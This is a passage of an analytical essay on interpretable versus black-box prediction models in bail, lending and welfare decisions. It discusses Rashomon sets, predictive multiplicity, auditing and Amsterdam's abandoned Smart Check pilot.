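Suppose a court releases everyone with 10 points or fewer and requires bail from the rest. A 19-year-old who has never missed a court date has 8 points and goes home. If he had missed one, he would have 14 points and need bail, while a 40-year-old who had missed two would have 10 and still go home.

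Jung and colleagues estimate that this rule would release 84 percent of defendants without bail, whereas the judges released 69 percent, and that the share who miss court would rise from 13.3 to 13.6 percent. A random forest using 64 facts about each case did almost exactly as well as the table.

Part of the gain came from consistency. Some judges released over 90 percent of defendants without bail, and others released only half. Judges also released young defendants who had missed four or more court dates about as often as older defendants who had missed one.

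These estimates have the same weakness as the New York simulation. For defendants whom the rule would treat differently from the judge, the researchers predicted the outcome from recorded facts, assuming that judges had not acted on anything important outside the records. Their conclusions held up when they tested this assumption. The weakness also affects the table and the random forest in much the same way, so it casts less doubt on the comparison between them. At least for this decision, the table provided most of the benefit of prediction without a black box.

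### How a simpler model can hurt a disadvantaged group

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, raise a different objection to simple models. Such a model puts people who differ in relevant ways into the same category and gives them all the category's average. The paper proves that when one group is disadvantaged, for every simple model there is a more complex one that is more accurate and accepts more people from that group.

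Imagine that 200 people apply to a lender, 100 from an advantaged group and 100 from a disadvantaged one. Two facts determine how likely they are to repay:

| | Chance of repaying | Advantaged applicants | Disadvantaged applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean record and savings | 95% | 56 | 6 |
| Clean record only | 75% | 24 | 14 |
| Savings only | 70% | 14 | 24 |
| Neither | 50% | 6 | 56 |

Applicants with the same record and savings are equally likely to repay, whichever group they belong to. The second group is at a disadvantage because fewer of its members have both a clean record and savings.

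The lender has money for 20 loans and uses a simple model that includes only applicants' records. It picks at random among the 100 applicants with a clean record. On average, 4 loans go to disadvantaged applicants and 17.5 of the 20 borrowers repay. If the lender instead first accepts the 6 disadvantaged applicants who have both a clean record and savings, then picks the other 14 at random from everyone else with a clean record, about 8 loans go to disadvantaged applicants and 17.9 borrowers repay. The simple model hurt those six applicants because it left out their savings.

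The second theorem concerns the lender's incentives. Among applicants with a clean record, more of the advantaged group also have savings, so 89 percent of that group would repay, compared with 81 percent of the disadvantaged group. A lender that sees only records can therefore increase its profits by discriminating, while one that also sees savings gains nothing from knowing an applicant's group. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare this to an experiment by Agan and Starr, who found that racial gaps in employers' callbacks grew after laws stopped employers from asking applicants about criminal records.

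The theorem does not show that replacing a points table with a black box would help disadvantaged people. The better rule in the example puts members of the disadvantaged group first. A lender that used both facts but ignored group would choose among the 62 people with a clean record and savings. Nineteen borrowers would repay, but only about 2 loans would go to disadvantaged applicants, half as many as under the simple model. ECOA generally bars lenders from favoring applicants by race or sex. Kleinberg and Mullainathan note that a group could also be defined by something decision-makers are allowed to consider, such as a disadvantaged area or school.

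The proof also assumes that the complex model outputs each person's true chance of repaying. A real developer has to estimate that chance from limited data, and might do no better with 400 inputs than with five.

### When an audit does better than a ban

Rudin would ban black boxes where an interpretable model performs as well. In *Unpacking the Black Box*, Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) ask when a regulator should ban complex models and when it should allow but audit them. In their mathematical model, a lender wants accurate predictions, while the regulator also has another goal, such as similar approval rates across groups. The regulator can't understand the lender's whole model, so it can only fit a weighted sum of a few inputs to the model's scores and require those weights to have certain values. The lender meets that requirement and designs the rest of the model to serve its own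 goal.

For a disagreement of this kind, and with quadratic losses, allowing complex models is better for the regulator if

error in summarizing (*L* − *R*) < error in summarizing *R*

where *L* is the lender's ideal model, *R* is the regulator's, and each error is what the best weighted sum of a few inputs fails to capture. If the two sides disagree mainly about how much a couple of inputs should count, the regulator can audit those inputs and let the lender use the rest. If the disagreement is spread over hundreds of inputs in complicated ways, a ban may be safer.

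To reduce a gap between groups, the regulator should check the inputs that best predict which group an applicant belongs to. A general-purpose explanation may leave these out, because it summarizes whatever affects the scores most.

Blattner and colleagues tried this on about 300,000 people who had opened a credit card in 2012. They built a black-box model with 518 inputs and approved anyone whose predicted chance of repaying was at least 85 percent. The table compares this model with a weighted sum of five inputs. The squared error measures how far the predictions were from what happened, so lower is better.

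| Lender's model | Lead of non-minority applicants in approval rate (percentage points) | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Black box, no audit | 4.6 | 0.093 |
| Five inputs only | 1.8 | 0.110 |
| Black box, general audit | 0.9 | 0.103 |
| Black box, targeted audit | 0.0 | 0.103 |

The audited black box was both fairer and more accurate than the five-input model, but a weighted sum of five inputs is a weak competitor. The researchers did not test an additive model with a curve for each of fifty inputs, which would still be readable. Their result is therefore good evidence against requiring very crude models, but much weaker evidence against Rudin's narrower ban.

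The audit also requires a regulator willing to impose it. The CFPB has little legal basis for requiring the targeted version because it removed disparate impact from Regulation B. Under this arrangement, only the regulator receives the results, so a refused applicant learns nothing from them.

### Access, missing outcomes and delay

Outsiders can test a model only if they can get its data, as ProPublica could in Florida. They also need to know what happened afterward, which is usually known only for people who were accepted. A bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. New York City's audits of hiring tools don't need outcomes because they compare only the scores that different groups receive. Such an audit can reveal a gap between men and women, but a tool that scored everyone at random would pass it.

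Outcomes also take time to observe. Blattner and colleagues counted defaults over two years, and a lender could refuse many thousands of people in that time. The researchers add that bad results may reflect bad luck, such as a recession, and that a regulator who punishes lenders for such results may make them too cautious. They therefore recommend both checking models before they go into use and penalizing lenders for bad outcomes.

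A model can pass a test on old records and fail in new conditions. The New York bail data end in 2013, before the state abolished cash bail for most misdemeanors and nonviolent felonies in 2020. Hospitals have already had a similar problem. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan tested a widely used model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its developer had reported an AUC of at least 0.76, but the researchers measured 0.63 at their hospital, and the model missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis. Independent testing found the problem, but only after hundreds of hospitals had adopted the model.

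Even a well-tested score may not improve decisions. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) analyzed a field experiment that gave a judge the PSA score in randomly chosen cases and withheld it in the others. Providing the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or defendants' behavior. This is the kind of trial London wants. Testing the PSA's accuracy on past records could not have measured these effects.

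Someone must also decide what counts as passing. *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts using a national database* (2025) presents two models that predict reoffending better than existing tools and satisfy at least one definition of fairness. Its authors think the models perform well enough for British police to consider using them. But as the COMPAS dispute showed, a model that passes one fairness test often fails another, and no audit can determine which test matters most.

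The hardest case for this view is a person whom an otherwise good model has wronged. Suppose an audit shows that a parole score is wrong about only 5 percent of prisoners. Glenn Rodríguez would still want to know whether he was one of them, and he could not learn that from the audit. A defender of testing could propose letting him correct his answers and have the score recalculated. That would fix wrong inputs without revealing the formula, but it would not answer Rudin's point that nobody can sensibly adjust a secret score for new facts.

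### Planted faults and random approvals

An experiment in lending could help show whether outcome testing is enough. A regulator would have lenders approve a small random share of the applicants their models would refuse, perhaps one in fifty, and cover the losses. After two years, it would know how many of the refused applicants in each group would have repaid. Lending suits this approach because a default costs only money. A court could hardly release dangerous defendants at random, so the evidence for bail models will remain weaker.

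The second experiment would compare testing models with reading them. Researchers would plant known faults in a set of models, such as an input that stands in for race, a mislabeled column, or a pattern like the one for asthma that holds only under current practice. One team would get the models' decisions and the outcomes, while the other would get equally accurate interpretable models to read, with the same faults planted in them.

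If the first team found nearly as many faults, and found them before the models would have harmed many people, regulators could reasonably approve models without requiring that people can read them. If the people reading the models caught faults that the outcome data did not reveal, as the doctors did with asthma, good test results would not be enough to show that a model is safe.

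## The case against using prediction for these decisions

Some critics dispute that a forecast is a reasonable basis for deciding about someone, though people who test models and people who read them usually accept it. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue that systems that decide this way fail to deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency their developers promise, mostly because of problems that a more readable model would not fix. The city of Amsterdam ran into several of these problems when it built a readable model to select welfare applications for investigation, and it abandoned the model in 2023 after a live pilot.

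### Eight systems and seven flaws

Wang and colleagues define predictive optimization as using machine learning to predict something about a person's future and making a decision about that person based on the prediction. A college does this if it admits applicants based on a model's predictions of their first-year grades, but not if it just requires a minimum test score or uses a model that copies admissions officers' past choices.

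They searched 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 likely examples and chose eight with serious consequences for people. The summary on Wang and colleagues' project website lists what each system should predict and what it predicts instead:

| System and decision | What matters | What the model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS: release before trial | Risk before trial | A new arrest within two years, or a missed court date |
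| Allegheny Family Screening Tool: investigating a family | Child maltreatment | Foster care, or repeated reports, within two years |
| HireVue: hiring or interviewing | Job performance | Success after joining the firm |
| EAB Navigate: extra help for students | Dropping out | Varies, such as enrollment until next fall |
| Upstart: loans and their rates | Creditworthiness | Repayment or future salary |
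| Facebook: sending a welfare check | Suicide risk | Whether someone was judged to be at high risk |
| Optum ImpactPro: a program for high-risk patients | Medical risk | Health care costs |
| Velogica: life insurance and its price | Insurance risk | Death, or a lapsed policy |

The gap between the last two columns is one of the seven flaws. Patients who have trouble getting care cost less than equally sick patients who get it easily, so a model that predicts costs can fail to identify them.

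Even a correct prediction may not be enough to decide what to do. Suppose a model correctly predicts that a defendant will miss her hearing. She may have forgotten the date or be unable to get time off work, and jail is a poor remedy for either. Wang and colleagues cite research in which simple reminders reduced missed court dates, and other research in which higher bail made reoffending more likely.

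Jon Kleinberg and three coauthors argued in 2015 that many policy problems need only a prediction, just as someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella only needs to know whether it will rain. One of their examples was hip and knee replacement, which does little for a patient who dies within the year. Giving the operations of the riskiest 10 percent of patients to healthier people would avert 10,512 futile operations but postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived. Wang and colleagues object that this gets nearly four decisions wrong for each one it gets right, and that the model ignores who would benefit most. The count is a little unfair, since each postponed operation would go to another patient who also needs one.

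Models also make mistakes about people unlike those in the training data. In some places that use the PSA, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in the data behind the tool, so courts there may jail people whose real risk is low. Accuracy is also limited because some crimes happen on impulse. In the Fragile Families study, even thousands of facts about each child did not make the children's futures predictable.

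The other flaws are unequal error rates, appeals that use up the staff time the system was meant to save, and gaming. One proposed score would have given donated kidneys to the patients likely to live longest with them. The proposal failed partly because patients whose kidneys gave out young would have had a better chance of getting a transplant, so people with kidney disease would have had less reason to protect their remaining kidney function.

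### Who should have to prove what

An interpretable model would help most with appeals, and Wang and colleagues recommend one for that purpose. It would do little about a badly chosen outcome or unfamiliar defendants, and it could be easier to game. Wang and colleagues note that FICO preferred simpler models to slightly more accurate complex ones because people could interpret them, yet credit scores still have several of these problems.

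"Against Predictive Optimization" checks each of the eight systems for each of the seven flaws, but its evidence is uneven. For COMPAS, it has concrete evidence of six flaws. For well over half of the 56 combinations of system and flaw, including all seven for Velogica, the evidence is partial or circumstantial, often because the developer disclosed so little. The paper shows that the flaws are common, but not how much harm they do or whether older ways of deciding are any better.

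Wang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that predictive optimization should count as illegitimate until its developer shows otherwise. Journalists and civil rights groups now have to prove harm one system at a time. Under the proposal, developers and the organizations using their systems would first have to answer 27 questions about the seven flaws. The standard would be highest when a government imposes a burden such as jail on someone who cannot go elsewhere, and low when a travel agency predicts who might want a vacation. Even a three-line points table would need a justification, whereas under Rudin's ban a seller could satisfy the regulator by offering a readable model.

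### Seeing a system without power over it

In *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford question the common assumption that seeing inside a system lets people understand it and then hold its owner to account. They argue that either step can fail. An organization can disclose so much that nobody finds the important part, or change the system after people have studied it. If the owner can ignore what is found, exposure may only make people cynical. Transparency also leaves individuals to obtain the information, interpret it and act on it. Ananny and Crawford would rather examine the whole arrangement of people, institutions and software than look only inside the model.

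For example, a defendant can check every point in her PSA score, but she has no say in the local table that turns the score into release conditions.

But power without information is not much use either, as Glenn Rodríguez found at his second parole hearing.

### Amsterdam's readable model

After the SyRI ruling and the childcare benefits scandal, Amsterdam hoped to show that a government could use such a model fairly. In 2019, the city had begun designing Smart Check to choose which welfare applications to send to investigators, who can demand bank statements and visit people's homes. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) reports that the main aim was to keep people out of debt, because applicants who receive too much must repay the excess.

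The city gave journalists several versions of the model and ran tests for them on its own data. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the results. Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine trained on 3,400 past investigations. Its 15 inputs included assets, previous benefits and the number of addresses on file, but not sex, nationality or age. It flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. According to the city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, an employee had to confirm each flag before a full investigation began.

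The city also consulted widely, as the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) recounts. Its data protection officer, a municipal privacy commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved. The Participation Council, a committee that includes welfare recipients, persuaded the city to drop age and some other inputs but still wanted it to stop the project. In March 2022, the council argued that the model was disproportionate because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent.

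Tests of the first model that year showed a clear gap by nationality:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose to equalize the second row because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly. By the measure in the last row, the model was already harder on Dutch applicants. Northpointe and ProPublica similarly drew opposite conclusions from the same COMPAS scores because they used different measures.

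To correct the gap, the data team changed how much each past case counted in training. It gave more weight to cases of people with a Western nationality, and less to those of people with a non-Western nationality, among applicants whom officials had found worth investigating. It did the reverse among applicants with nothing to investigate. Afterward, the two groups were about equally likely to be wrongly flagged, and in internal tests the model was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers. But a gap between full-time parents and other applicants had widened. The city had not checked for that gap, and Lighthouse Reports found it later.

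### The pilot and the decision to stop

In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model. The model wrongly flagged women 22 percent more often than men and Dutch applicants more often than others, reversing the original bias. Lighthouse Reports also found that investigations increased, while the share that turned up a real problem barely changed.

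The city's account is more favorable. A project overview on openresearch.amsterdam states that in the final evaluation the model appeared to work better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The sources also disagree about the setup. The Pulitzer Center article says a person reviewed every application alongside the model, whereas Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the old screening, so the city could no longer compare the two.

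A pilot of this size could plausibly be "inconclusive." Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were men and the model wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women, a difference of 22 percent. If the model wrongly flagged men and women at the same underlying rate, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 15 percent of the time. The city would have needed roughly 6,400 applications for an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of this size.

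Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted to keep testing for about another year, but he accepted that the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the project. He later told the city council that he would have found it hard to defend a pilot that showed "enormous bias." The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

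### Did readability fail?

Critics can reasonably say that it did. Officials could inspect all 15 inputs and their curves, but according to the published accounts, they found each bias by counting errors in each group. The training data also had two of the flaws on Wang and colleagues' list. Officials had marked more than half of those cases as worth investigating, although caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of recipients, and the city admitted that these labels were open to interpretation. A model trained on doubtful labels reproduces them, even if it is interpretable.

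Defenders can answer that the city found the problem within months, before the model went into regular use. In the childcare benefits scandal, the false accusations continued for six years. Rotterdam, which had a similar welfare model, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether vulnerable groups were flagged too often.

The defenders are right that openness and testing helped in Amsterdam, but neither requires a readable model, so the case is better evidence for testing than for readability. If the city had built a black box and counted its errors in the same way, it would have found any such gaps just as quickly. The Participation Council could object to age as an input because the city had disclosed the list of inputs, and the owner of a black box can disclose that list too.

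Smart Check is also an imperfect test of Wang and colleagues' argument. It learned from officials' verdicts on past cases, so it was closer to the college model that copies admissions officers' decisions than to a forecast of anyone's future. Part of the failure also looks fixable. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher cutoff would have prevented the excess flags, though not the reversal of the bias.

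### Back to the caseworkers

When Amsterdam stopped the pilot, it went back to caseworkers, who by the city's own analysis wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a bit like no decision." A month before the pilot ended, in Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), the city's executive had opposed a ban on algorithms and agreed with its auditors that bias in human decisions is at least as hard to detect as bias in algorithms. The city promised a report on bias in human decisions but has postponed it several times. Its safeguards for human decisions on benefits are much less strict than the tests Smart Check had to pass. An unfinished 2024 letter, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie*, lists them: a second employee checks each decision, and staff can take a course on working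 without prejudice.

This is a strong reply to anyone who would simply return to human discretion. But Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council said the council had always considered the caseworkers' existing process discriminatory too, and wanted the city to deal with rising living costs and burdensome paperwork instead.

Wang and colleagues also propose alternatives to the model and the caseworker. One is a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard. Another is a set of published categories, like those used to decide who got the first COVID-19 vaccines in the United States. People could understand and argue about a rule that put health workers and the elderly first, and work out roughly when their own turn would come.

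But those categories also relied on prediction, since older people had priority because they were more likely to die. Someone also has to set the minimum standard for a lottery, usually by judging who is likely to succeed. Johnson and Zhang, two defenders of prediction whom Wang and colleagues discuss, add that officials rarely test whether such categories achieve their purpose, and that organized groups lobby to be included. Wang and colleagues accept much of this, conceding that lotteries may be unsuitable for bail and that a flawed predictive system may be legitimate if every alternative is worse.

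Giving up prediction could subject more welfare applicants to needless investigations. Suppose 70 of 1,000 applications contain a serious error. Investigators who pick 100 at random will find about 7 errors and bother about 93 people for nothing. With a selection method that is right half the time, they can find 7 errors in 14 investigations. Until 2007, Amsterdam visited every applicant's home, which treated applicants equally but intruded on all of them.

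The case for prediction is weaker when providing more help would remove the need to choose. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, asked why it did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. That algorithm would still make predictions, but a person flagged by mistake would get an unnecessary letter rather than a home visit.

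### A trial with four arms

A city could compare these options by assigning applications at random to four groups. Caseworkers would select cases for investigation in one group, a readable model in another, and a short published rule in a third. In the fourth, the city would spend the same amount on helping people fill in the forms correctly and would investigate a few cases at random. Investigators who did not know how each case had been chosen would also check a random sample of unflagged applications, because the city could not otherwise learn what each method had missed.

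The city would then count needless investigations, missed errors and later debts in each group, broken down by sex, nationality and parenthood. It would need many thousands of applications, and probably several years, to detect differences as small as those in Amsterdam.

If the model clearly did better than the other three, and kept doing so as applicants changed, it would be hard to keep presuming that such systems are illegitimate, at least for welfare checks. If help with the forms prevented as many debts, Wang and colleagues would be right that the city had been predicting a problem it could have prevented. A court could run a similar trial comparing reminders and transport to hearings with decisions based on a risk score, provided it did not jail anyone just for the experiment.

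## Why an equally accurate simple model may exist

Rudin's proposed ban on black boxes would apply only where an interpretable model predicts equally well, and her manhole project is only one example of such a case. She and several coauthors have since tried to explain why such models should exist for most high-stakes decisions. They start from the fact that many different models usually fit the same data about equally well. This can also be awkward, because these models often disagree about individual people.

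### Many models with nearly the same error

Many different models can fit the same data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman (2001) named this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which four witnesses tell different stories about the same crime. In his example, an analyst wants the best equation that uses only five of 30 inputs. There are about 140,000 ways to pick the five, and many of the equations usually come within 1 percent of the lowest error, though they differ in which inputs appear to matter. When Breiman trained a small neural network 100 times from random starting weights, he got 32 distinct solutions with about the same error.

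Breiman thought accuracy generally required complexity, and his random forests beat single decision trees on all ten datasets he tried. The size of the advantage varied a lot. The forest cut the error from 12.4 to 3.4 percent in recognizing letters, but only from 25.3 to 24.2 percent in predicting diabetes. Rudin attributes the gap partly to Breiman's tree-building program, which chose one condition at a time.

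The Rashomon set consists of all the models of a given kind whose loss is within a small margin of the best one's. In symbols, a model *f* belongs to the set if

*L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(*f*₀) + *θ*

where *L* is the loss, such as the share of past cases a model gets wrong, *f*₀ is the best model of that kind, and *θ* is the margin. Suppose a lender tries six models on 1,000 past loans:

| Model | Wrong predictions |
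|---|---|
| Boosted trees with 400 inputs | 200 |
| Neural network | 203 |
| Random forest | 204 |
| Additive model with 12 curves | 206 |
| Points table with five lines | 209 |
| Points table with three lines | 226 |

With a margin of one percentage point, the set includes any model with up to 210 mistakes, so the five-line table is in it. With a margin of half a point, the limit is 205 and only the three black boxes remain. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) notes that the right margin depends on the application. If the table really makes nine more mistakes per 1,000 people than the boosted trees, it would make 900 more among 100,000 applicants. But if the two models disagreed about 100 of the 1,000 people, chance alone would often produce a difference that large. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019)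 therefore recommends a margin wide enough that the set probably includes the model that will do best in actual use.

### From a large set to a simple model

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2022), in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, argue that a large Rashomon set probably contains a simple model. Their argument has three steps:

1. Take a large class of complex models, such as combinations of decision trees, and a smaller class of simple models within it, such as single trees.
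2. Suppose at least one simple model is in the Rashomon set of the large class. An analyst who searches only the simple class will then find a model whose error on past cases is, with high probability, not much above the true error of the best complex model. The difference is at most the margin plus an allowance for chance, which is 1.5 percentage points for 10,000 cases and 99 percent confidence.
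3. The larger the Rashomon set, the more likely it is to contain a simple model. If the simple models are scattered at random among the complex ones, the chance that at least one of them is good is about 1 − (1 − *r*)ᴺ, where *r* is the share of complex models that are good and *N* is the number of simple models.

With 100,000 simple models, that chance reaches 99.5 percent even if only 0.0053 percent of the complex models are good.

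The researchers admit that random scattering is artificial. In another theorem, they assume instead that similar models have similar losses and that every good complex model has a simple one close to it. Under these assumptions, if the Rashomon set contains many complex models that differ clearly from one another, it must contain at least as many simple ones. But the second assumption includes much of what a skeptic would dispute. A decision tree can approximate any smooth curve, for instance, but a close approximation may need far more branches than anyone could read.

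The proofs assume that simple models are well placed among the complex ones. To test whether this holds in practice, Semenova and colleagues ran five methods, from logistic regression to boosted trees, on 38 datasets. They estimated the size of each dataset's Rashomon set, using a margin of five percentage points, by sampling decision trees. Wherever the set was large, all five methods performed within about five points of one another.

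This supports the theory, although five points is a wide margin for decisions about jail or credit. The measured sets were also far smaller than those in the random-scattering example. Even a "large" set contained only about one tree in 10³⁹, so a randomly scattered class of simple models would need more than 10³⁹ members to be likely to include a good one. The simple methods must therefore have done well for some reason other than luck.

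The experiment also suggests an easy test for developers. If several very different methods perform about equally well on new cases, the harder search for a simple model is probably worthwhile. Similar results do not guarantee a large set of accurate models, however, because the methods sometimes performed alike when the set was small.

### How noise helps simple models

Random outcomes bring the error rates of good and bad models closer together. If chance reverses a share *ρ* of the outcomes, a model's expected error becomes

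*ρ* + (1 − 2*ρ*) × original error

Suppose a complex model misclassifies 10 percent of people and a simple one misclassifies 15 percent. If chance reverses 20 percent of the outcomes, their error rates rise to 26 and 29 percent. The gap shrinks from five points to three, so someone willing to accept any model within four points of the best would now accept the simple one.

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, describe another way noise favors simple models, which depends on the analyst's choices:

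1. Noise makes a model's mistakes vary more from one sample of people to another.
2. A complex model therefore fits the accidents of its training data and does worse on new cases.
3. The analyst notices this when testing the model on held-out cases and switches to a simpler class, such as shallower trees.
4. In the simpler class, a larger share of the models is good, which makes it easier to find one that is simpler still.

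They proved the first step for several kinds of noise and the fourth for decision trees under certain assumptions. They also tested the fourth step on 19 datasets and found the expected pattern. When they randomly reversed up to 25 percent of the outcomes in 12 datasets, the number of good trees rose on average. They acknowledge that the evidence for a link between noise and large Rashomon sets is mostly experimental. The 2022 study also found large Rashomon sets in some datasets with little noise, so noise is not the only cause.

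More data weakens this second effect. In their formula, the main penalty for noise shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of cases, so a lender with 100 times as many past loans faces about a tenth of the penalty. A national bank may therefore gain more from a complex model than a county court would.

Arrests are noisy because they depend on events after the prediction, such as whether the person finds a job, whom they meet, and whether the police catch them. Semenova, Rudin and Parr expect many such small random events to add up, so that people who will reoffend look much like people who won't when the prediction is made. They think loan defaults may behave similarly, and an illness or a layoff can make a careful borrower default. Job performance is probably noisy too, since it depends on the manager, the team and whatever work comes up, and employers often measure it by a supervisor's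 opinion.

How noisy an outcome looks also depends on the model's data. Dana's first lender never sees her payday-loan repayments, but her second lender does, so it can predict some defaults that look like bad luck to the first. The extra data could favor a complex model, but the first lender could also add a line about payday loans to its table.

### Where the argument stops

*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) applies the theory mainly to structured data with noisy outcomes. Rudin's exception for images and language still holds, although *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) introduced the first method for approximating the Rashomon set of image models. The models this method finds are designed to be easier to interpret, but they are still neural networks and no substitute for a short table.

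The theory is also of little help when an outcome has almost no noise and depends on many interacting causes. In an artificial dataset called Monks-2, the right answer is yes when exactly two of six attributes have their first value, and no otherwise. A points table with a single cutoff can give a yes for two or more, but it cannot then give a no for three. Semenova, Rudin and Parr found a tiny Rashomon set for this dataset, and their five methods performed very differently on it. The rule can be stated in one sentence, so a readable model exists, but not as a short points table.

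### When equally good models disagree

Two models that are each wrong about 20 percent of people can disagree about 40 percent of them if they make their mistakes about different people. More generally, Marx and colleagues proved that the best model and any rival in the Rashomon set can disagree about at most

2 × the best model's error + the margin

of the cases used to fit them. So the noise that makes an accurate simple model more likely also leaves more room for disagreement.

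Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measured a related problem by retraining the same kind of model on different samples of the data. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied points tables that could replace RisCanvi, a risk tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. The three studies found:

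| Study | Models compared | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Marx and colleagues | Linear models up to 1% less accurate than the best, on ProPublica's COMPAS data | The choice of model affects 44% of people, and one rival alone reverses over 17% of predictions |
| Cooper and colleagues | 101 random forests trained on different samples of the COMPAS data | For nearly a quarter of people, the prediction is close to a coin toss |
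| Singh and Castillo | 78 points tables for Catalan prisons | About 30% of people get conflicting predictions, but two random tables agree about 91% of the time |

The figures are not directly comparable. Marx and colleagues looked for the models that disagreed most, so their figure is a worst case. Cooper and colleagues included models regardless of accuracy, so their figure measures how much a prediction depends on which past cases the developer happened to have. For about half of the people, at least 19 of the 101 random forests disagreed with the majority. Random forests are black boxes, so developers would not avoid this disagreement by choosing a black box over an interpretable model.

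The Catalan result is more reassuring. The tables disagreed mostly about people near the cutoff, even though they gave very different weights to the same facts. But Singh and Castillo compared only the tables their search had found. They also required every table to have similar error rates across groups and never to lower a person's risk for an unfavorable fact. These conditions probably reduced the disagreement.

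*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes disagreement about predictions from disagreement about which inputs the predictions depend on. Both kinds of disagreement affect the value of an explanation. The 24-year-old with two prior offenses, whom some CORELS rule lists would flag and others would clear, could get a faithful reason for a result that an equally good list would have reversed. Two lenders with equally accurate points tables might both refuse Dana, one citing her debts and the other her missed payment. Both notices would be true, but she would not learn from either that the other table existed.

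### What to do about the disagreement

Freiesleben and colleagues would count disagreement among equally good models as a reason for a lender to reverse a refusal. An applicant can use that argument only if someone finds the other models. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes programs that list every good model for small decision trees, and a faster method from 2025 that finds nearly all of them. A complete list is generally infeasible for neural networks. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) recommends training many models on resampled data with different settings, keeping the accurate ones, and counting how many disagree about each person. Varying only the data or only the settings would miss some disagreements.

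Breiman's remedy was to average many models, which makes predictions more stable and often more accurate but makes the result harder to understand. In *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026) try to keep the benefits of averaging in a model people can understand. They correct past cases that no good model can predict, fix local biases, and reconcile pairs of models that disagree. Developers can then train a single interpretable model to reproduce the reconciled predictions. The same rule would then apply to everyone, though the person affected might still want to know how close the decision was.

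Singh and Castillo instead give each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the 78 tables produces, on the principle that doubt should favor the accused. Among 1,881 people released in 2019, this lowered the false positive rate to 27.8 percent, from an average of 43.0 percent for single tables. The false negative rate rose from 17.0 to 31.1 percent, so the policy missed many more people who did return to prison. The drop in false positives may come partly from the training data, which for 2015 to 2018 included only people who reoffended. Tables fitted to such data will tend to predict too much reoffending, and taking the lowest score partly corrects for that.

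### The search for a less discriminatory model

If several models are equally accurate, a company cannot defend its choice among them by accuracy alone. Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022) argue in *Model Multiplicity* that having several such models lets a company choose a fairer one, but also makes it harder to justify rejecting an applicant who would have been accepted under another.

In a US disparate-impact case, the plaintiff can answer a company's justification by pointing to an equally effective but less discriminatory method, as *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) explains. An applicant without the model or the data can hardly do that. Emily Black and coauthors argue in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) that companies should have to make a reasonable search themselves. They point out that legal authorities have sometimes considered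 whether a better alternative exists when assessing the company's own justification, not just the plaintiff's answer. The argument now has less force in federal consumer lending law, because the CFPB removed disparate impact from Regulation B, but it still applies to hiring.

Black and her coauthors think an equally accurate but less discriminatory model almost always exists. Singh and Castillo's program searches for one by minimizing the largest gap in false positive or false negative rates between any two groups, while keeping the error within a chosen margin of the best table's. With a margin of one percentage point, it found tables whose largest gap was about five points among the people released in 2019.

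But the benefit over an ordinary points table was small, because ordinary tables already had average gaps of only 2.5 percentage points in false positive rates and 5.9 in false negative rates among the same people. On the training data, their gap in false positive rates had been 30 percentage points. A company could therefore choose a model for its small gaps on past cases and find different gaps among new applicants. A legal duty to search would need to include testing the chosen model on records the developer had not used to find it.

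## How accurate interpretable models are in tests

In theory, a simple model can often match a complex one on structured data, but a lender still has to find that model and test it. In most published tests, the best generalized additive models come within a point or two of boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees and have long been the standard black boxes for such data. Newer black boxes called tabular foundation models have a larger lead over the additive models. For résumés and interviews, there is little evidence that any interpretable model can do the same job as a language model.

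### Additive models against standard black boxes

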